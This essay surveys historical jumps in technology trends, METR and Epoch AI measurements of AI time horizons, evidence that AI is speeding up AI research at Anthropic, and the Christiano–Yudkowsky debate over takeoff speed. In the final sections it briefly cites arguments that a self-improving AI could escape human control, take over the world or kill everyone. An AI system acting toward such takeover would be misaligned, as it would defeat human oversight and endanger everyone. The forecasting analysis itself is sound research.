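New physics contributed to two of the jumps. Splitting atomic nuclei releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction, and AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to this difference. The superconductor belonged to a family of ceramics that superconduct at temperatures physicists had thought impossible. But new physics rarely has this effect. Grace looked at a list with about 70 twentieth-century discoveries of similar importance, and few of them seemed to bring a new capability straight away.

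Other jumps happened because someone set out to make them. As far as Grace could tell, the Great Eastern existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. The Paris Gun was meant to frighten Parisians, and its makers accepted a small shell and poor accuracy to get the range. AI Impacts attributes many records for ships and tall structures mainly to a person having the means and the desire to build something big.

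This may explain why jumps are most common in measures that nobody is mainly trying to improve. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A jump in one feature also does not always make a product more useful. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

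Even the atomic bomb was not clearly a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself in 1920 and $16,800 from an additional atomic bomb in 1946. Spreading development costs over the nine bombs built by then raises the second figure to $111,000. These estimates are crude, and they favour TNT because they leave out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares atomic bombs with firebombing. It estimates that they were competitive during the war, even with development costs included, and became about ten times cheaper by 1950, which is very fast progress but still took five years. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a general reason: people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and there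 are usually plenty of small ones to find.

### How far the sample exaggerates

The cases are far from a random sample. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions by offering a reward, asking on social media and searching the web for graphs with abrupt bends, and kept some of those it could find data for. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump, and the project treats that share as an upper limit for technologies in general. The trends also overlap, since the Pyramid of Djoser alone accounts for three of the twelve jumps.

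The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which includes candles, condoms, radar and roller coasters. He read about each one and judged whether it had ever jumped off its trend. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called the jump big for 12 technologies, or 24% of the 50.

Sempere's list is closer to a random sample, but his standard is looser because he relied on his own impression instead of a measured trend. For example, he counts the printing press as a big jump, but AI Impacts has figures for book production only every fifty or a hundred years, and with data that sparse, a jump a century ahead of the trend is not unusual. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a plausible big jump, and found large robust jumps in three.

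Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 would survive a stricter test, which leaves four technologies out of 50, or roughly 10%. The technologies that did jump took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that came later. These figures imply a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1% for technologies in general. AI Impacts also gets about 0.1% a year for large robust jumps, averaged over its trends. The match is weaker support than it seems, because AI Impacts chose its cases for their jumps and Sempere's figure depends on his guess.

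### Who could have seen the jumps coming

A reader of Sempere's study objected that a few specialists seeing steady progress on some metric hardly matters if everyone else was taken by surprise. The reader asked whether large ships were a continuous development from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan.

Most of the ten events had precursors that outsiders could see. Brunel's ship took years to build on the bank of the Thames, and the George Washington Bridge also went up in public. Telegraphs already worked on land, and an attempt to lay an Atlantic cable had failed in 1857. Newspapers reported the speed and range of aeroplanes, and the Daily Mail offered a prize for flying across the Atlantic. Grace argues that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have foreseen the missile's jump, though an outsider would have had trouble predicting the date of a secret Soviet test. Specialists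 in superconductivity had about a year's notice, because a related ceramic was discovered in 1986.

The Paris Gun's targets had no such warning. Grace suspects that a gun like it had been feasible for some time but not worth building. If so, there was no technical trend to watch, and only knowledge of German plans would have helped them foresee it.

As with the warning signals in past population collapses, precursors like these are easier to pick out in hindsight.

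The atomic bomb took a long time to develop, but most of that work was hidden. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Journals published both results within about two months. In the spring of 1939 a Paris team under Frédéric Joliot reported that each split releases more neutrons, which could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. Until then, anyone who read the physics journals could follow the research.

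The physicist Leo Szilard had already been urging colleagues not to publish such results, and during 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission. In March of that year Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated, in a secret memorandum for the British government, that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. The true amount was much larger, but the estimate made a bomb look practical. From then on, the public record understated what insiders knew. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried work on fission. He recognized this as a clue and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

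Physicists inside the Manhattan Project could see one threshold coming almost to the day. In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was stacking layers of graphite and uranium into a pile. The neutron count in the middle rose with each layer, and the team plotted a quantity based on its reciprocal, which falls to zero at the size where a chain reaction sustains itself. Extending 1/y to zero to date an eruption uses the same method. The team's line reached zero at about the 56th layer, and on 2 December the pile ran with 57. This switch from an inert pile to a reactive one is a different event from the jump in explosive power. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mean the switch, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

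Outsiders had no comparable data to plot. No explosive was twice as powerful as TNT until the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but Vice-President Harry Truman didn't learn its purpose until after he became president in April 1945, and most of the world didn't find out until that August.

Even a perfectly informed observer would have had less than seven years' warning of the atomic bomb, counting from the discovery of fission. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it realised that it could.

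### What the frequency implies for a new technology

At a rate of 0.1% a year, a given measure of a technology has about a 1% chance of a large robust jump within ten years. The rate depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts gets about 0.02% a year when it pools the years of all its trends, because a few trends that span thousands of poorly documented years make up most of the total.

The chance that at least one of many measures jumps is much higher than the chance that any particular one does. With twenty unrelated measures, each with a 0.1% chance of jumping a year, the chance that at least one jumps within a decade is about 18%. Real measures of one technology tend to move together, which lowers that number. Still, people who look back for a measure that jumped will often find one, even though a measure chosen in advance will usually stay near its trend.

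AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than ten years' progress as rare in measures that people naturally care about. Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps had turned out to be more common than she used to think. Both can be true if most of the jumps are in secondary features. Even rare jumps can matter a great deal, since large, robust ones accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

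The average rate of jumps is only a starting point for judging a new technology. A jump is more likely if the measure shows no progress until some other quantity passes a threshold, if the technology uses a new source of energy, or if someone is about to spend far more on it than anyone has before. In these cases, a flat record is weak evidence against a jump, because the progress leading up to it is happening in some other quantity, and perhaps in secret.

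A jump can be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 K a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 K a year afterwards. But faster progress did not follow every jump. Egypt built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

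## Measured AI capabilities since 2019

AI ability has no natural measure like a ship's tonnage, and test scores are a poor substitute because they stop at 100%. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring them by the length of the tasks they can do, judged by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This measure, called the time horizon, has no ceiling. Researchers have since fitted many kinds of growth curve to it.

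### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts their average experience at about five years. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for writing and running code, then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

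chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a one-half chance of success. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is half an hour.

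The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of just over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a program can check the answer. The people who set the times knew nothing about the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the work people pay for.

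### How the doubling time depends on the start date

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

The picture changed as newer models arrived. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the method, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The growth per year below follows from the doubling times on the new tasks:

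| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 row keeps the old estimates for the three earliest models, which METR did not test again.)

If growth were truly exponential, the start date of the fit would not change the doubling time, apart from noise. Here a later start gives a shorter doubling time on both sets of tasks, which is a sign of acceleration. A later start also leaves fewer AI models in the fit. The revision covers 14 models, only 11 of which advanced the frontier.

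Forecasts depend heavily on which row is used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. Starting from Opus 4.5, that would happen in mid-2028 at the doubling time since 2019, in September 2027 at the one since 2023, and in February 2027 at the one since 2024.

The mix of tasks also affects the slope. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated how long the rest would take them.

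Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

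The best models crossed that easy stretch of the scale between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes. Some of the speed-up in the table may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't account for all of it, because the horizon then rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 113 days, on a part of the scale where Fithian found the relation close to regular.

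Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. With a doubling time of three and a half months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date when the trend reaches any threshold by only about four months. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

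### The latest horizons

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last range is wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Even so, it was already half the 24 hours Cotra had forecast for the end of the year. Technical choices also began to affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed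 earlier ones less.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. A month later METR (2026) tested the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not find an upper limit to its ability. The results were consistent with either a model roughly on trend or a much stronger one.

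On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements with new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. The horizon is still growing much faster than it did before 2024, but the public figures don't clearly show the doubling time getting shorter since then.

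Time horizons have also risen quickly for models answering without written reasoning. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra without this step. Its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, whereas the researchers' earlier median forecast was about seven minutes by 2028. Longer written reasoning therefore doesn't account for all of the recent progress.

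### Four metrics and eight curves

A single measure can bend because of a fault in its scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April by a research group that tracks AI trends, therefore looked for acceleration in four:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with data back to March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
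- An index built from several mathematics tests, from school competitions to research problems.
- An index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The two purpose-built indices use a standard model from educational testing. In this model, the chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-curve as the solver's ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor. A straight line on either index therefore means the odds are growing exponentially, as they do when a chess program's Elo rating rises steadily.

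The same is true of the logged time horizon, because an exponential is straight on a logarithmic axis. When Epoch AI calls the trend in this metric linear, the horizon itself is growing exponentially, and any upward bend in the line means that it is growing faster than exponentially. The eight curves in the study translate as follows:

| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon | What the horizon itself does |
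|---|---|
| One straight line | Grows exponentially |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for others | Grows exponentially, jumps, then grows exponentially at a new rate |
| One line, or two lines with a break between them | Grows exponentially with at most one break |
| A line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time | Grows super-exponentially, never infinite |
| A quadratic | Grows super-exponentially, never infinite |
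| A power of time above 1 | Grows super-exponentially, never infinite |
| An exponential | Grows as a double exponential, never infinite |
| A hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of later models. It then added one more model to the fit and predicted again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. It scored each curve mainly by its typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the data, changed which curve scored best. It repeated the comparison on four versions of the data, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress.

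Three of the four metrics had accelerated, and the pair of separate lines fit all three best. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months of that date, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power used for each answer.

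WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This may be because developers had not trained their models for its strict limits. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest acceleration.

The three accelerating metrics all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no scale of AI ability has units of equal size, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the choice of scale. A single faulty scale is a less likely explanation when metrics with different scales accelerate at about the same time, but these three overlap too much in subject matter to show that AI ability in general sped up.

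### Why this is not yet a hyperbola

A model with two straight lines requires the growth rate to rise only once, after which the doubling time could stay constant indefinitely. This model fit best, but several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on each metric, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of data on information technology.

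None of the eight curves the study tested on the time horizon is an ordinary hyperbola, in which the horizon's growth rate rises as a power of the horizon itself. The eighth curve is a hyperbola in the logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon's growth rate rises with the square of that logarithm.

A rough calculation shows how long the two possibilities could stay close together. Start from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours and a doubling time of three and a half months. In one case the doubling time never changes. In the other, growth is hyperbolic with a feedback exponent of 0.15, at which the growth rate would have doubled over the 90-fold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5:

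| Months after November 2025 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 18 hours | 39 hours | 620 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Hyperbola (ε = 0.15) | 20 hours | 56 hours | 22,000 hours | 14 million hours |

The hyperbola reaches its singularity in September 2028, when the exponential curve is at about two working years. After ten months, however, the two curves differ by less than 50%, while the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of twelve. GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September 2026, is close to the exponential curve at about one working week, but the measurements are too uncertain to rule out the hyperbola.

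### The same record as a product of S-curves

If acceleration is hard to pin down, so is a coming slowdown. The February 2026 paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that a levelling-off explains METR's data at least as well as exponential growth. Its simplest version fits one S-curve to the horizons and puts the turning point, where yearly gains are largest, on 6 June 2025. Its main version has two parts:

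h = γ₁·B·(1 + γ₂·R)

B is the ability of the underlying language model and R is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. On this account, growth came first from bigger models and more data, then from reasoning as those earlier gains ran out, and it will end unless another breakthrough follows.

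The paper also proves that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first. As each curve levels off, it stops contributing to the growth rate, which falls in steps until the product is flat. The growth rate of such a product never rises, so the fitted version can accelerate only because reasoning enters as an extra factor partway through.

On the data used for fitting, the single S-curve was typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. This is weak evidence for the S-curve because errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the few most recent models, as the earliest had horizons of only seconds. METR also fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and that no later data were available for testing, but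 such data now exist.

The single S-curve failed first. Its turning point was around June 2025, when the best time horizons were about 100 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Sandberg and colleagues found the same error in other fitted S-curves.

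The two-part version lasted longer because its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives seven to eight hours on that date, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May. The projection flattens after July. R was just past its midpoint that month, so it could at most double, which suggests a ceiling not far above 15 hours, less than half a working week.

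The forecast plateau has not appeared so far, and measured capabilities have also exceeded the exponential forecast, which assumed a doubling every seven months. Overlapping S-curves could still explain this growth if a third wave of progress began before the second ended. But a model that adds a new wave whenever growth continues no longer predicts when growth will stop.

### Judgment and everyday work

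The November update also included tasks with no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Each is a single result, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing.

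Data from inside companies suggest that horizons on everyday work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with METR-style horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would put them about a year and a half behind horizons on the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October, so the delay is getting longer. Four months is a short record, and the two horizons come from different methods. Still, this is the most direct evidence that research as a whole follows a different curve from checkable tasks.

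### Acceleration at Anthropic

Public tests can show that models are improving faster, but not why. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. METR got some of that evidence in 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

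METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

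The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Part of the change may also be a one-off jump. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, and the redrawn graph also needs a steeper slope. But a jump raises the level only once, so this smaller slope would give lower forecasts than a fit without a jump.

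METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Causes other than AI probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic at first credited the upward bend to advances by human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an undated summary of the public index's limits.

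This would be a second acceleration, because METR's baseline period already includes the first year of reasoning models. Two rises in the growth rate within about two years look more like the result of a feedback loop than a single rise would, and AI help with research is the kind of cause such a loop requires. The evidence is still thin, because the second rise appears mainly in one company's index and is not clear in the doubling time of METR's public horizons.

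Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have weighed it themselves.

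The public record was weakest from May to November 2026, when inside evidence would have been most useful, because METR had no reliable way to measure horizons above 16 hours. At a doubling time of three and a half months, the frontier horizon would have more than tripled over that period. METR's assessment also drew on models that the public had not yet seen. By 23 September, METR had judged one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but it did not publish that view until 9 November (METR, 2026).

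Anthropic's public and private reports also differed. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning line.

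## Models and arguments about the run-up to advanced AI

AI researchers have argued for years about what the outside world would see before AI progress became explosive. Some expect the economy to speed up first, while others expect it to look normal until shortly before the explosion. Most on both sides accept that growth could eventually become extremely fast, so they mainly disagree about the years just before that.

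### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018 Paul Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This could be tested against output statistics. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, so it would be an unmistakable warning.

Christiano argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and that this version will already be useful enough to raise growth enormously. He called this outcome a slow takeoff. The name is confusing because AI transforms the economy earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

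A hyperbola meets the test if its feedback exponent, ε, is 2 or less. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes 2^ε times as long as the next, so the doubling before a one-year doubling takes 2^ε years, which is four or less exactly when ε is at most 2. The exponents fitted to economic history are much smaller. With ε = 1, the previous doubling takes two years, and with Roodman's 0.56 it takes about a year and a half. Anyone who expects the test to fail therefore expects a more abrupt acceleration than in the hyperbolas fitted to past output.

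AI Impacts looked for past failures of a more general version of the test. A failure occurs when output doubles in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many years. The only failures seem to be between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, though the data for those periods are very rough. The Industrial Revolution was not a failure by this definition.

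A transition can pass the test and still give little notice. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can fully replace people and whose output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to the human level, so total output has already doubled once. The table compares this case with a hyperbola, assuming that human output grows 3% a year:

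| Before the first one-year doubling begins | 5 years | 2 years | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth over the past year, hyperbola (ε = 1) | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| Output growth over the past year, AI output tripling yearly | 3.3% | 11% | 36% |
| AI's share of output in the second case | 0.5% | 11% | 37% |

In the second case, growth five years beforehand looks normal. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by only about 26% over the previous four years, so the test would fail.

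### Why the economy might give no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI suddenly killed everyone, with no intermediate stage of very fast growth.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a small difference in design can have a huge effect. If each generation of neutrons in a nuclear pile is 0.999 times the size of the last, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. He thinks AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold, in which case a system just below it would look unimpressive. He also points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact on the world.

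His other main reason is that law and bureaucracy hold back the economy more than a shortage of ideas does. Designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would add little to output. In his view, an AI powerful enough to get around such obstacles would also be powerful enough to end the world. Weaker but useful systems could therefore exist for years without raising growth much.

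### The answer from competition and investment

Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is weak because evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Past technologies give his view some support, since jumps were most common in features that nobody was mainly trying to improve.

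He makes a similar argument about self-improvement. If one AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have got there first. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research as a whole at some point, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. The change would be very fast, but people would see its early stages.

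Companies look hard for improvements where the profits are large. If a training run could produce an AI able to take over the world, a run costing half as much six months earlier should already have been hugely profitable. Christiano expects that by then companies will have invested trillions of dollars and found most of the easy improvements. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved so suddenly because a large laboratory had entered a field of small teams, and that this can't happen again once everyone is spending heavily.

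Yudkowsky replies that this assumes investors already know which approach will work. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear pile worked outside the areas where most money was being spent. A company could likewise spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million, even in an industry worth trillions. Christiano accepts that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

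Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement before any AI catastrophe. They discussed coding assistants, which were then new. Christiano guessed that income from them would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a sudden leap would surprise him much, which makes his view hard to refute with early data.

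In 2023 Christiano argued that AI revenue could still provide evidence against a sudden takeoff. Suppose that people who expect a sudden takeoff think annual AI revenue just before it could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six ranges have been ruled out, so the odds should shift threefold towards the gradual view.

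Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the calculation. He thinks today's language models are not early versions of the AI that will matter, so their revenue is not evidence about takeoff. He added that translation alone is a $60 billion industry, so anyone could have predicted that ordinary AI would earn at least a billion. Christiano replied that a ceiling needs an explanation of why $1 trillion should be possible but not $10 trillion. This is a reasonable challenge, but the threefold figure still depends on a range of forecasts that his opponents never made.

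### AI revenue in 2026

AI revenue has now passed the $100 billion mark. Companies often report a run rate, which is a year's revenue estimated from a short recent period:

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of July (OpenAI: August) | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | – |
| End of November | – | $50 billion |

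The summer figures come from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which warns that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way. Anthropic's run rate had risen sevenfold since the end of 2025, doubling about every two and a half months. It then grew much more slowly, reaching $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At the average pace from July to October, it would double in about nine and a half months. The slowdown was uneven, since the run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

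Quarterly revenue followed the same pattern. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and by 45% in the third, when it reached $16.8 billion. The company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

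OpenAI's third quarter was also strong, with revenue of $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the run rate then hardly changed in two months and was 20% below the company's target at the end of November. People inside OpenAI blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and customers who were not spending more.

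The two companies' latest run rates add up to about $131 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. In the scenario where AI output triples every year, AI reaches that share a little over six years before the first one-year doubling begins, which would put the doubling in about 2033. This estimate is rough because the revenue figure excludes other AI companies and the value customers get beyond what they pay, but includes money that pays for chips and electricity produced by other industries.

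The figures fit Christiano's view that AI would earn large sums before transforming the economy, although Anthropic's growth was far faster than the annual doubling he had guessed for coding assistants. They don't contradict Yudkowsky, who never ruled out large profits. A two-month stall at one company doesn't show that AI has stopped improving, because prices and competitors also affect the company's sales.

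Investment is closer to the conditions Christiano described. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. The company expects to incur about half of that cost by the end of 2030, so the spending is too spread out to be the one-year jump that would have changed Christiano's mind.

### Output as a late indicator

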